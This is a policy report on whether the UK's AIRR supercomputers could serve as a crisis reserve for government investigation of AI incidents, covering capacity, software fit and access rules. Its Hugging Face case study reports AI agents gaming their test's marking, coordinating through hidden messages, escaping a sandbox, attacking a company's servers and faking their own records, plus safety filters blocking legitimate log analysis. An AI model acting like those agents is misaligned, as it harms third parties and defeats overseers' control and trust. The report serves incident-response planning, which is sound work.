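# The UK's AI Research Resource Supercomputers as a Crisis Reserve for Government AI Analysis

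## What a crisis reserve of computing would be for

The UK government funds the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of AI supercomputers run by two universities. The University of Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, which ranked eleventh in the world in November 2025, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The University of Cambridge hosts Zenith, and its earlier machine, Dawn, also joined the AIRR. Researchers and companies apply for time on the machines, mostly through the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and use it to model proteins, train language models for Welsh and Gaelic, or map pollution.

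A crisis reserve is computing that normally does other work but that a government can switch to its own analysis in an emergency. The AIRR is an obvious candidate because the state already pays for it and it is already running. The emergency would be an AI incident in which a model has done serious damage, or somebody has used one to do it, and officials need to find out within days what the model did and whether it could do it again.

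The officials best placed for that work are in the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests advanced AI models and has over 100 technical staff. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, along with a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* responded warily to that partnership. In the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI. They also said that it is not a regulator, so it works with the closed models that developers choose to share.

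### Where the AIRR came from

In spring 2023 the report *The Future of Compute* found that the UK had almost no supercomputers fit for open AI research. It recommended an AI research resource with 3,000 top-grade AI chips, which Tech Monitor reported was to be in place by that summer. The government responded with a £900 million fund and, at the start of July, asked the country's supercomputer centres which of them could house a large AI machine within twelve months. Bristol could, because it was already building another supercomputer and had five megawatts of spare power. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the builders' account, describes how they proposed 3,000 chips, the government asked them to go as large as the power supply allowed, and the machine ended up with 5,448.

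The government announced the award on 13 September 2023, seven weeks before it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues say this timing is why research on AI safety and trustworthiness is a priority for the machine. Safety seems to have become one of the AIRR's purposes with the summit, and is less likely to have come from the review. GovAI (2023), an AI policy research group, complained in a joint response that the review spent one short paragraph on the new risks of compute-intensive AI and made no practical recommendation about them. AISI's founding paper, published in the same month as the summit, promised the institute "priority access" to the AIRR for its tests and research but contains nothing about emergencies.

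The government added emergency use two years later, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which lists five principles for sharing out time on the AIRR. The last is to act fast in a crisis, under which the government will use the AIRR to "respond quickly to urgent or emerging needs, including public health threats and security scenarios". An AI incident would presumably count as a security scenario. But the principle is only two sentences long and does not specify what counts as a crisis, who declares one, how much of the AIRR the government may take or what happens to the people already using it. The roadmap's next action guarantees AISI a dedicated track of computing time, which AISI allocates itself, but this is for its regular work.

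The crisis principle is also missing from the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page, where a user would look for it. The page offers two access routes, neither of them for emergencies. The Gateway route is for researchers and organisations of all kinds, and the Rapid Access route is for small and medium-sized companies. The roadmap is also a policy paper from a government that has since left office, and the official website now labels it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government.

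### Three jobs for the machine

What would officials actually do with the computer once they had it? Four terms help here.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model. A file of one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte.

Running a model, or inference, means giving it text and computing its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chips read the model's weights for every token, so the weights have to be in the chips' own fast memory, and a big model needs many chips working together. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues note that inference needs storage that can send data to the processors quickly along many parallel paths, while training also needs storage that can write quickly, because the machine keeps saving copies of its progress.

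Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that changes a model's weights. An investigator might use it to test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed. It needs more memory than inference, often several times more, because the machine must hold the corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is doing from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Someone who uses a model over a network normally cannot do this because they see only the text it returns.

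With that in hand, there are three jobs that a government might want done.

Job (a) is to run an open-weight incident model. Anybody can download the weights of such a model, so investigators need no one's permission to run it. The computer has to hold the weights, and if the model acts as an agent, running commands and using software to work through a task, it also needs ordinary servers beside the AI chips. Those servers have to be a sealed environment. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents misbehaved in AISI's own routine cyber testing in summer 2026. Because the investigators hold the weights, they can also fine-tune the model and look inside it. This is a realistic case, since AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, do about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four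 to seven months before them.

Job (b) is to run a closed model whose developer has handed over the weights. The computing is the same in principle, but the developer may have written its software for other chips. Investigators would also want the instructions, tools and filters that surrounded the model at the time of the incident, because the weights alone are not the system that caused it. The weights would need much stronger security, since they may be among the most valuable things the company owns.

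In job (c), the incident model stays with its developer. Investigators get the logs, and perhaps permission to query the model over a network, and try to reconstruct what happened and reproduce it. A large incident produces far more logs than people can read, so investigators need a second model to read them at great speed. That model doesn't have to be the incident model, so a government machine that can run any strong open-weight model is already useful for job (c).

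### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and tells it to break in through that flaw. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40% of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic marking. They discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the marking worked. OpenAI says the agents escaped onto the internet from 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the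 public on 21 July. The two models involved were a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

For about a week, then, Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it did not even know whether the model was open or closed. Jobs (a) and (b) both require knowing which model was involved, so that left reading the logs, which held more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen passwords in-house, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It advises others to have a capable model vetted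 and ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

A national supercomputer would have added little at this stage, because Hugging Face had its own chips and people who knew how to use them. A hospital trust or a water company has neither. If AISI had a tested open-weight model already loaded on the AIRR, it could have made a large difference to such a victim without needing anything from any AI developer.

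The second stage was to find out why the agents had done it. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published on 26 August. OpenAI let them in voluntarily, and METR took no fee. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the list of seven questions with them, and could strike out anything not already public, although METR reported that no important redaction went unexplained.

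The material consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had left for each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what single agents thought and did, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which had come from a search for signs of intrusion. When they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three. OpenAI later estimated that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators did not have a nearly complete set until their third visit, and some important findings, such as the agents' success in faking parts of their own records, came only then.

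The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read it all, with about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The filters interfered here too until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which METR called very helpful.

A fraction of Isambard-AI, one of the AIRR's supercomputers, might well have been enough to meet this demand. Four hundred million tokens a minute is about 6.7 million a second, or some 1,200 a second for each of the machine's 5,448 chips. That rate was a ceiling rather than an average, and models process text much faster when reading than when writing. But the difficulty of getting complete data from OpenAI, not a shortage of computing, held up the investigation, and a British supercomputer would not have made the transcripts arrive sooner.

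A separate machine would have improved the work in one respect. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but it was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one instance its write-up did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out. An open-weight model from another developer, running on a computer outside OpenAI's control, would not have had the same conflict of interest, though it might have been a somewhat weaker reader with its own biases. OpenAI would also have had to let the transcripts leave its premises, which is a lot to expect from a company that allowed METR to publish only thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning.

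The larger gap was METR's lack of access to the research model, which drove about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigation therefore did not address whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The direct way to find out is to run the model again in different circumstances, which is job (b). METR could not do this with its credits, but a national supercomputer could have, provided it first received the model's weights.

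Besides the model's weights, a faithful rerun would have needed a sealed copy of OpenAI's test environment with its flawed software store, a stand-in for Hugging Face to attack, and enough chips to run hundreds of agents for days. A few copies of the model, questioned one at a time, might never have shown the behaviour, because it arose among many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, of which about 1,200 found the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

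## The machines, and whether a frontier model would fit on them

If OpenAI had handed over its research model after the Hugging Face break-in, whether one of the AIRR's machines could have run it would have depended first on memory and then on software. The machines in Bristol and Cambridge differ on both.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips are Nvidia GH200s. Each one combines an ordinary processor, the Grace, with an AI chip (a GPU) of the Hopper generation, the best that Nvidia was selling when Bristol ordered the machine in 2023. Four GH200s make a node, or one server in the supercomputer, so there are 1,362 nodes. Each GPU has 96 GB of fast memory, which gives a node 384 GB. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues list another 512 GB of slower memory per node. This memory is attached to the ordinary processors, but the GPUs can use it too.

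A model too big for one node has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results for every token over Slingshot, HPE's supercomputer network. Each chip has its own Slingshot connection of 200 gigabits a second. This is much slower than the links between the four chips inside a node, so each copy of a model is best spread over as few nodes as possible. The main store holds about 20 petabytes (20,000 terabytes) on flash drives, and the whole machine draws less than 5 megawatts.

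Isambard-AI was built in two phases. The first has 42 nodes in a single cabinet, with about a petabyte of its own storage, and shares a prefabricated data centre with Isambard 3, a supercomputer without GPUs. The second has the other 1,320 nodes, in twelve cabinets on the same site. In an emergency, a government that wanted to take over only part of the machine would naturally look at the first phase, which has 3% of the chips, so it matters how large a model its 42 nodes can hold.

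Isambard-AI is no slower than it was, but it has slipped down the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, as other countries build new machines. It ranked 11th in 2025. By June 2026 it was 13th, at 216.5 petaflops, or 216.5 million billion calculations a second (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). In the November 2026 list, the top ten did not change and a new Korean machine entered at 12th, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that a new American machine, Lux, entered at 14th. These two entries should put Isambard-AI in 15th place.

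The ranking is a poor guide to AI work. It measures how fast a machine solves equations with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. AI companies also seldom enter their largest machines. A better comparison is with the world's installed AI computing, which the research group Epoch AI estimates, in figures that 翁 quotes, to be equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The GPU in a GH200 is essentially an H100, so Isambard-AI has less than one part in 2,700 of the total.

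### Zenith, and what became of Dawn

Cambridge's contribution to the AIRR used to be Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel Data Centre GPU Max 1550s, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful with AMD MI355X chips, as insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported. The university officially launched the resulting machine, Zenith, around June, and early access began in August 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

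A Zenith node has eight GPUs with 288 GiB of memory each, or about 2.5 TB in total, as much as six nodes of Isambard-AI in Bristol. Together, the eight GPUs can read their memory at 64 terabytes a second. Matching that speed would take sixteen of Isambard-AI's GPUs, or four nodes.

The guide doesn't give the number of nodes in Zenith, the Cambridge machine, but it can be estimated from the TOP500 list. The June 2026 list ranked Zenith 68th, at 34.77 petaflops, with 156,672 "cores". This figure adds the cores of the ordinary processors (128 per node) to the compute units of the GPUs (256 in each MI355X, so 2,048 per node). Dividing 156,672 by 2,176 gives exactly 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs. The same calculation for Isambard-AI gives 1,260 nodes, 102 fewer than it has, so a benchmark run can leave some nodes out. Zenith therefore has at least 576 GPUs. It has probably slipped a few places in the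 ranking since June, because 27 new systems entered the November list.

Some reports give Zenith twice its actual size. Capacity's *amd powers 41pc of new top500 systems* counts the machines ranked 67th and 68th in the TOP500 as parts of Zenith. The two machines have identical hardware, but the TOP500 lists the 67th as Sunrise, at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority is based. Only nuclear fusion researchers will use Sunrise, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*, so it does not belong in the AIRR's total.

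Even Zenith's 576 GPUs may not all be the AIRR's. The guide lists two programmes whose funding users should acknowledge, the AIRR and the more general scientific computing programme, the National Compute Resource, but does not specify how they share the machine. Isambard-AI has more than nine times as many GPUs as Zenith and nearly four times the computing power at 16 bits, although Zenith's newer AMD GPUs are each about two and a half times as fast. It is therefore generous to call Zenith the UK's largest "AI-for-science platform", as the University of Cambridge's *Zenith* does.

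Dawn may no longer be running, so an emergency plan shouldn't count on it. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* described it as one of the AIRR's two machines in June 2026, and the AIRR's main page still named it on 25 August. By November that page named Zenith instead, which shows only that the government has stopped advertising Dawn. The Zenith guide, which Cambridge wrote for a service that began in August, still mentions Dawn among the systems that people log in to, so Dawn was probably running then. Neither Cambridge nor the government seems to have announced a closing date. The loss would be small, since Dawn uses Intel's GPUs, which fewer AI programs support than Nvidia's or AMD's.

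### How many nodes a model needs

A trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight takes up 1 TB. Each Isambard-AI node has 384 GB of memory, so three nodes could hold the model. But a running model also needs working memory for the text it has processed, and three nodes would leave only about 150 GB for that. Four nodes are more realistic. That is 16 chips, or 0.3% of the machine. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 2 TB and needs at least six nodes.

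This is a realistic size. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in spring 2026, has about a trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each, so the file is around 600 GB and would fit on two nodes. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion weights at 8 bits each, would also fit on two, but only barely.

Developers of closed models rarely publish how large their models are, so this section repeats the calculation for a model with five trillion weights. At 8 bits per weight, the model needs 14 nodes, because 13 fall short by 8 GB. With the same allowance for working memory, it needs about 20 nodes, or 1.5% of Isambard-AI. Unless the frontier developers' models are far bigger than this, Isambard-AI could easily run one copy of any of them.

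A single Zenith node could hold the trillion-weight model even at 16 bits, so that model could run without passing results over the network. Three nodes could hold the five-trillion-weight model at 8 bits.

Interpretability work, or probing, mainly uses storage. Kimi K2.6 computes 7,168 numbers per token at each of its 61 layers, and saving all of them at 16 bits takes about 0.9 MB per token. A transcript of five million tokens, a plausible length in the Hugging Face case, would produce 4.4 TB. A hundred such transcripts would take up about 2% of Isambard-AI's main store, and in practice investigators would save only a few layers. But they would have to run the model on research software that exposes these numbers, which is slower than the software companies use to serve customers.

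Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, usually 16 bytes per weight. The machine stores each weight twice, at 16 bits for the arithmetic and at 32 bits so that small corrections are not lost to rounding. It also stores the latest correction, at 16 bits, and two running averages, at 32 bits each, that set the size of the next correction. In bytes, that is 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 16. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 TB, or at least 42 nodes.

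Isambard-AI's first phase has exactly 42 nodes, but their 16.1 TB of fast memory would leave only 0.1 TB spare, which is not enough to train with. Investigators could move the running averages into the slower memory of the ordinary processors. The job would then fit on the first phase but run more slowly. Or they could use about 64 nodes of the second phase, just under 5% of the whole machine.

The table gives the minimum number of nodes for each job, before any working memory.

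| | Isambard-AI, 1 trillion weights | Isambard-AI, 5 trillion weights | Zenith, 1 trillion weights | Zenith, 5 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model at 8 bits | 3 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Running the model at 16 bits | 6 | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42 | 209 | 7 | 33 |

Full fine-tuning of the larger model would take at least 15% of Isambard-AI or nearly half of Zenith, so other users would notice. Investigators can often use low-rank adaptation instead, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so it needs only somewhat more memory than running the model. An investigator who wanted to know how easily a model's safeguards can be removed would probably start with this method, using perhaps eight nodes for a model with a trillion weights.

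### How long the work would take

Once the model fits, fine-tuning is fairly quick. Like most large open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, about 32 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which is a lot, needs about 2×10^20 operations. In theory, 64 nodes could do that in well under an hour. Models of this kind are hard to train efficiently, but even at a tenth of the theoretical speed the job would finish within a working day.

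The AIRR awards time in GPU hours, each of which is one chip used for one hour. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips supply 130,752 GPU hours a day. Running the trillion-weight model on four nodes for 30 days would use 11,520 GPU hours, which is less than a tenth of one day's supply and slightly more than the UK government offers a first-time user on the Gateway route.

Copying the model to Bristol would not take long either. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second and 13 minutes at 10 gigabits. Connections in that range are common at large universities on Janet, the UK's academic network. The slowest link on the route limits the speed, though, and it may well be at the sender's end. At one gigabit a second, the trillion-weight model would take a little over two hours and the five-trillion-weight model at 16 bits would take 22 hours. Four nodes could then load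 the smaller model from Isambard-AI's own storage in seconds at the network's full speed, though minutes is more plausible. These delays are short compared with the weeks METR's investigators spent getting complete transcripts from OpenAI.

Retraining a frontier model from nothing is a different matter. Nvidia rates each of the chips at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Real training runs reach perhaps 35% of the rated speed. In 30 days, which is 2.6 million seconds, all of Isambard-AI could therefore perform

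5,448 × 990×10^12 × 0.35 × 2.6×10^6 ≈ 5×10^24 operations.

(The machine's advertised speed of 21 exaflops, which ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* quotes, would suggest far more. But it is a peak figure for 8-bit numbers, and it assumes that the chips can skip half of the arithmetic, which in most training they can't.)

DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek V3, a leading open-weight model when it appeared in December 2024, in about 2.8 million GPU hours on chips of the same generation as Isambard-AI's. Isambard-AI could supply that in three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2×10^25 operations for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5×10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025. At 5×10^24 operations a month, Isambard-AI would need four months to train GPT-4 and more than eight years to train Grok 4. The leading models of late 2026 have probably needed even more computation. So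 the AIRR could not retrain a current frontier model during an emergency, even if the government removed all other users from the machine and the developer supplied all its data.

Being unable to retrain an incident model matters less if investigators can get the copies its developer saved during training. The main reason to retrain would be to find out when a dangerous habit appeared, and an investigator with twenty saved copies could run each in turn, using 20 TB of storage and a few nodes at a time. The investigator could also start from a saved copy and repeat a short stretch of the later training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Half of Isambard-AI for a week supplies at most about 6×10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate, which might be enough to test one idea about where the habit came from.

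### What would break

A model's weights are only numbers, but the software that runs them is specific to the hardware, which the sums above don't account for. Isambard-AI's ordinary processors are Arm designs, whereas most servers use x86 processors from Intel or AMD. A program compiled for one kind won't run on the other without slow emulation. Bristol's engineers faced this problem because the nodes through which users would normally log in are x86 machines. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe how they turned some Arm compute nodes into login nodes, so that users could prepare their software on the kind of processor that would run it.

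This should be a small problem for an open-weight model. The standard libraries come in Arm versions, and thousands of people have already run the popular models on Nvidia's Hopper chips. AISI could do the remaining work in advance and keep a tested copy ready.

A closed model is harder to run. Its developer will have written private code to serve it, which splits the model over the chips, schedules requests and replaces slow steps with versions tuned by hand for particular hardware. If the developer uses Nvidia's recent large systems, much of this code may carry over, since many of those systems also pair GPUs with Grace processors. Google runs Gemini on chips of its own design, so its engineers would have to adapt a good deal of the code before Gemini could run in Bristol. With the developer's help, the work might take days. Without it, investigators would have to reconstruct the model's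 design from the weights and whatever documents came with them, which would take too long for an urgent inquiry.

Number formats can also cause trouble. Nvidia's newer chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, but Isambard-AI's Hopper chips can't. A developer that serves its model in such a format would have to convert it for Isambard-AI. The converted model may need more memory, and its output can differ slightly. A slight difference hardly matters for a single answer, but an agent that takes thousands of steps can end up doing something quite different after one changed word. Even on the developer's own machines, investigators could not expect to reproduce an incident step by step. They would do better to run the agents many times and count how often the behaviour recurs.

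Zenith has the opposite combination, with ordinary x86 processors and unfamiliar GPUs. Most AI researchers write their models in a library called PyTorch, which uses the same device names for AMD's chips as for Nvidia's. The University of Cambridge therefore tells users that code for Nvidia's GPUs generally runs unchanged. This applies to plain PyTorch, but hand-tuned Nvidia code still needs rewriting. Large open-weight models already run on AMD's GPUs. Mujtaba reports in *Zyphra & AMD Launch New Open AI Platform* that the company Zyphra runs a commercial service for DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 on the MI355X, although it wrote custom code to make them fast. GLM 5.1 is closely related to GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to read its logs.

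Zenith is also very new. Cambridge warns that torchrun, PyTorch's usual tool for starting a job on many chips, works only within a single node because communication between nodes fails. Two other tools work across nodes. The fault would not affect someone running a trillion-weight model, which fits on one node, but someone rushing to fine-tune one could easily lose a day to it.

Incidents that involve large teams of agents put the most strain on the hardware. One copy of a model can serve many agents at once, usually limited by working memory. Kimi K2.6's design needs about 70 kilobytes for each token an agent has in view, so an agent with 100,000 tokens in view takes up 7 GB. The trillion-weight model on four Isambard-AI nodes leaves around 500 GB free, enough for some 70 agents. The 1,200 agents that found the message board in OpenAI's test would need about 17 copies of the model on 68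 nodes, or 5% of Isambard-AI. On Zenith, where a node would have nearly 1.5 TB free, six nodes might be enough, though the agents would run more slowly. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 20,000 running at the same time would take up more than four fifths of Isambard-AI. They probably did not all run at once, and OpenAI has not said how big its research model is, so the true figure could be several times lower or higher.

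The agents also need computers to work on, and Isambard-AI's Arm processors are an obstacle. The attacks ExploitGym requires often depend on the processor's exact instructions and memory layout. OpenAI's copies of the target programs are probably for x86. If so, neither Isambard-AI's processors nor those of Isambard 3 next door, which are nearly all Arm too, could stand in for the machines under attack, and the Bristol site would need a few racks of ordinary x86 servers beside the supercomputer. Zenith's nodes have 128 x86 cores each, so they could run both the model and its targets, but having only 72 nodes would limit the number of agents.

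## Who controls the machines and how time on them is allocated

A handful of Isambard-AI's nodes could hold most models involved in an incident. To use those nodes, investigators would have to deal with two government departments, as well as UKRI and the university that runs the machine. The university has almost no say over who gets time on it.

### From the department to the machine room

Until July 2026 the AIRR and AISI belonged to the same department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That month the new prime minister split it up. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Responsibility for science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

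The fact sheet doesn't mention the AIRR, but BIST evidently took over the machines. UKRI used to decide on applications jointly with DSIT and now does so with BIST, which also published the AIRR's first evaluation in November.

So the officials who would investigate an incident no longer work in the department that controls the machines. This may not matter much in practice, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has a post in both departments (Howse and Figueiredo, *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government*, 2026). Narayan said in an October speech that the prime minister had also given him a seat at the cabinet table (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). AISI has moved closer to the top of government too, since its vice-chair is security adviser to a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office (Cabinet Office, *Dr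 Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). But if the two departments disagreed about an emergency, somebody above both would have to settle it, whereas in June a single secretary of state could have done so.

BIST leaves most of the administration to UKRI. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* invited early users to come forward "on behalf of" the department, and a joint delivery team from UKRI and the department still makes the final decision on most awards. The money for Isambard-AI passed through UKRI and one of its research councils, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, as a grant to the University of Bristol. Equipment that a university buys with a UKRI grant normally belongs to the university, so the government presumably paid for the machine without owning it and controls it through the conditions of the grant.

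One of those conditions seems to be that Bristol doesn't choose the users. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) is the part of the university that operates Isambard-AI. Its *Applying for Access* explains that BriCS isn't allowed to grant computing time, add to an award or extend a project's end date. If an investigator phoned at midnight, staff would have to refer them to UKRI, even if half the machine were idle, and UKRI's published contact is an email address.

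The UK government also counts five suppliers as partners in the AIRR: AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia. None of the access routes gives them a vote on who uses the machines. But Bristol requires users to comply with the licences for the software on the system, so a supplier could object to a use that broke its licence.

### The routes onto the machines

The government and UKRI have offered five main routes to computing time since the AIRR opened. Only the two smallest are open in December 2026.

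| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours | Time to use them | Wait for access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | up to 10,000 | 3 months | about 1 month | open |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized UK companies | up to 20,000 | 3 months | up to 2 months | open |
| Innovator | as for Gateway | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 1 to 2 months after the deadline | closed January 2026 |
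| AI for Science | UK universities, research bodies, charities and companies | 200,000 to 1 million | not given | not given | closed December 2025 |
| AI Open Access | UK universities, companies, public sector and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | at least 5 weeks after the deadline | closed July 2026 |

Gateway is the general access route. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, revised in October 2026, sets out its current rules. A member of the delivery team gives each application a light review, and the team releases time in fortnightly batches. A user who has used 90% of an award can ask once for an extra 50%. The route has become faster since the previous year's guidance, under which UKRI (2025) reviewed applications monthly and allowed up to two months.

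Despite its name, Rapid Access is the slower of the two. It serves companies that are developing AI products but have not yet launched them. UKRI (2025) described it as a way to get computing "at short notice", but allowed up to two months to provide it. BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists Rapid Access with the same size of allocation, alongside this year's larger call.

UKRI (2025) allocated the larger Innovator awards through a procedure that it has since extended to Gateway. Two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community assessed each application, and their assessments placed it in one of three tiers. The top tier got computing time first, the middle tier got what remained, and the bottom tier got nothing. When there was not enough time for every application in a tier, UKRI chose between them partly at random.

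Suppose UKRI has 2 million GPU hours and every applicant wants 100,000, which is enough for 20 awards. If 12 applications reach the top tier, all 12 succeed, and the middle tier competes for the other eight places. If the middle tier has 20 applications, each has a 40% chance in a simple draw. If 25 applications reach the top tier, five of them miss out and the middle tier gets nothing. The usual argument for such a draw is that reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't reliably rank the good ones. That makes sense for research, where a disappointed applicant can try again, but a draw would be an unsuitable way to decide whether somebody may investigate a cyberattack. Gateway also gives priority to applicants who have never used the AIRR, which would count against those with the most experience of running models on it.

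Applicants for AI for Science needed experience of GPU computing and a project in a field such as fusion, medicine or materials. An independent panel of AI researchers, scientists and supercomputing experts judged the proposals, according to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025).

Its successor, AI Open Access, covers similar fields and took over some of the Innovator route's subjects. Applicants judge each other's proposals under the rules in *AI open access call* (2026). Each receives up to five to review, and UKRI automatically rejects anyone who misses the review deadline. The call offered up to 8 million GPU hours, equal to Isambard-AI's full capacity for 61 days. The largest possible award, 1.4 million hours, would keep 160 GPUs, or 40 nodes, running continuously for a year.

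Some time on Isambard-AI is allocated outside these calls. AISI has its own track, and permanent academic staff at Bristol can apply to the university for amounts well below a Gateway award. The site govdiff (2026), which tracks changes to official pages, recorded that the government added a call for cloud computing to the AIRR's web page in July 2026.

Sovereign AI is the body most likely to compete with a crisis reserve for computing time. It is a government-backed venture fund that invests in technology start-ups and also gives them time on Isambard-AI. BriCS lists it as an allocating body separate from UKRI, with its own applications and contacts. Neither BriCS nor UKRI states the size of the fund's share in its guidance to applicants.

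Sovereign AI also ran the AIRR's quickest known competition. While Isambard-AI was still in testing, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited researchers in universities and public research organisations to answer 17 questions. The call opened on 30 June 2025 and closed a week later, and the organisers promised a panel of AI researchers would judge the answers "rapidly". Defence and national security was one of its four priority areas. The notice gives no date for the decisions, so the process may have taken much longer than a week. Still, the competition suggests the government can drop most of the paperwork when it wants to.

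### How full the machines are

The consultancy London Economics wrote the evaluation that BIST published in November, under a contract worth £265,224. BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* lists the government's questions, including whether the AIRR had led to more science, a more skilled workforce and "safer AI". This first report is a baseline evaluation, which records how a programme began so that later studies can measure change against it.

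London Economics studied how the two original machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, were set up and first used, and surveyed their users. Salmon (2026) reports the main results in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits of access outweighed the time and resources it took to get it, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. London Economics called the speed of construction "remarkable". Salmon mentions no result on AI safety.

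The survey is weak evidence of how well the access system works, because it covered only people who had got onto the machines. Applicants who failed or gave up waiting might have answered differently. Users also reported the innovations themselves, and some of those projects might have succeeded on other computers.

London Economics' finding on capacity matters more for a crisis reserve. It concluded that the AIRR had enough computing capacity to meet demand during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity" as further allocations began, particularly through Sovereign AI. Usage of Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has also exceeded the centre's expectations, according to its director. The university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that the machine served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first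 year. This total is much higher than London Economics' 414, probably because it includes companies and other organisations and may cover a longer period.

Another report for BIST, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimates current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion Nvidia H100 GPU hours a year, according to Salmon. That is hard to believe. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million hours a year, yet Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet around 15% of the UK's demand for advanced computing. On these figures, that would be 5 to 6 billion hours, more than a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. Either the two estimates use different definitions or one of them is badly wrong, so they don't help in working out how large a reserve the AIRR could spare.

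When the machines are busy, an emergency project may not get time on them unless other users are moved off. UKRI warns Gateway applicants that the time available in each batch depends on how many awards are running and how heavily the machines are being used. In a busy fortnight, a good application can fail for lack of room. UKRI doesn't carry it over to the next batch, so the applicant must apply again.

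### Applying in an emergency

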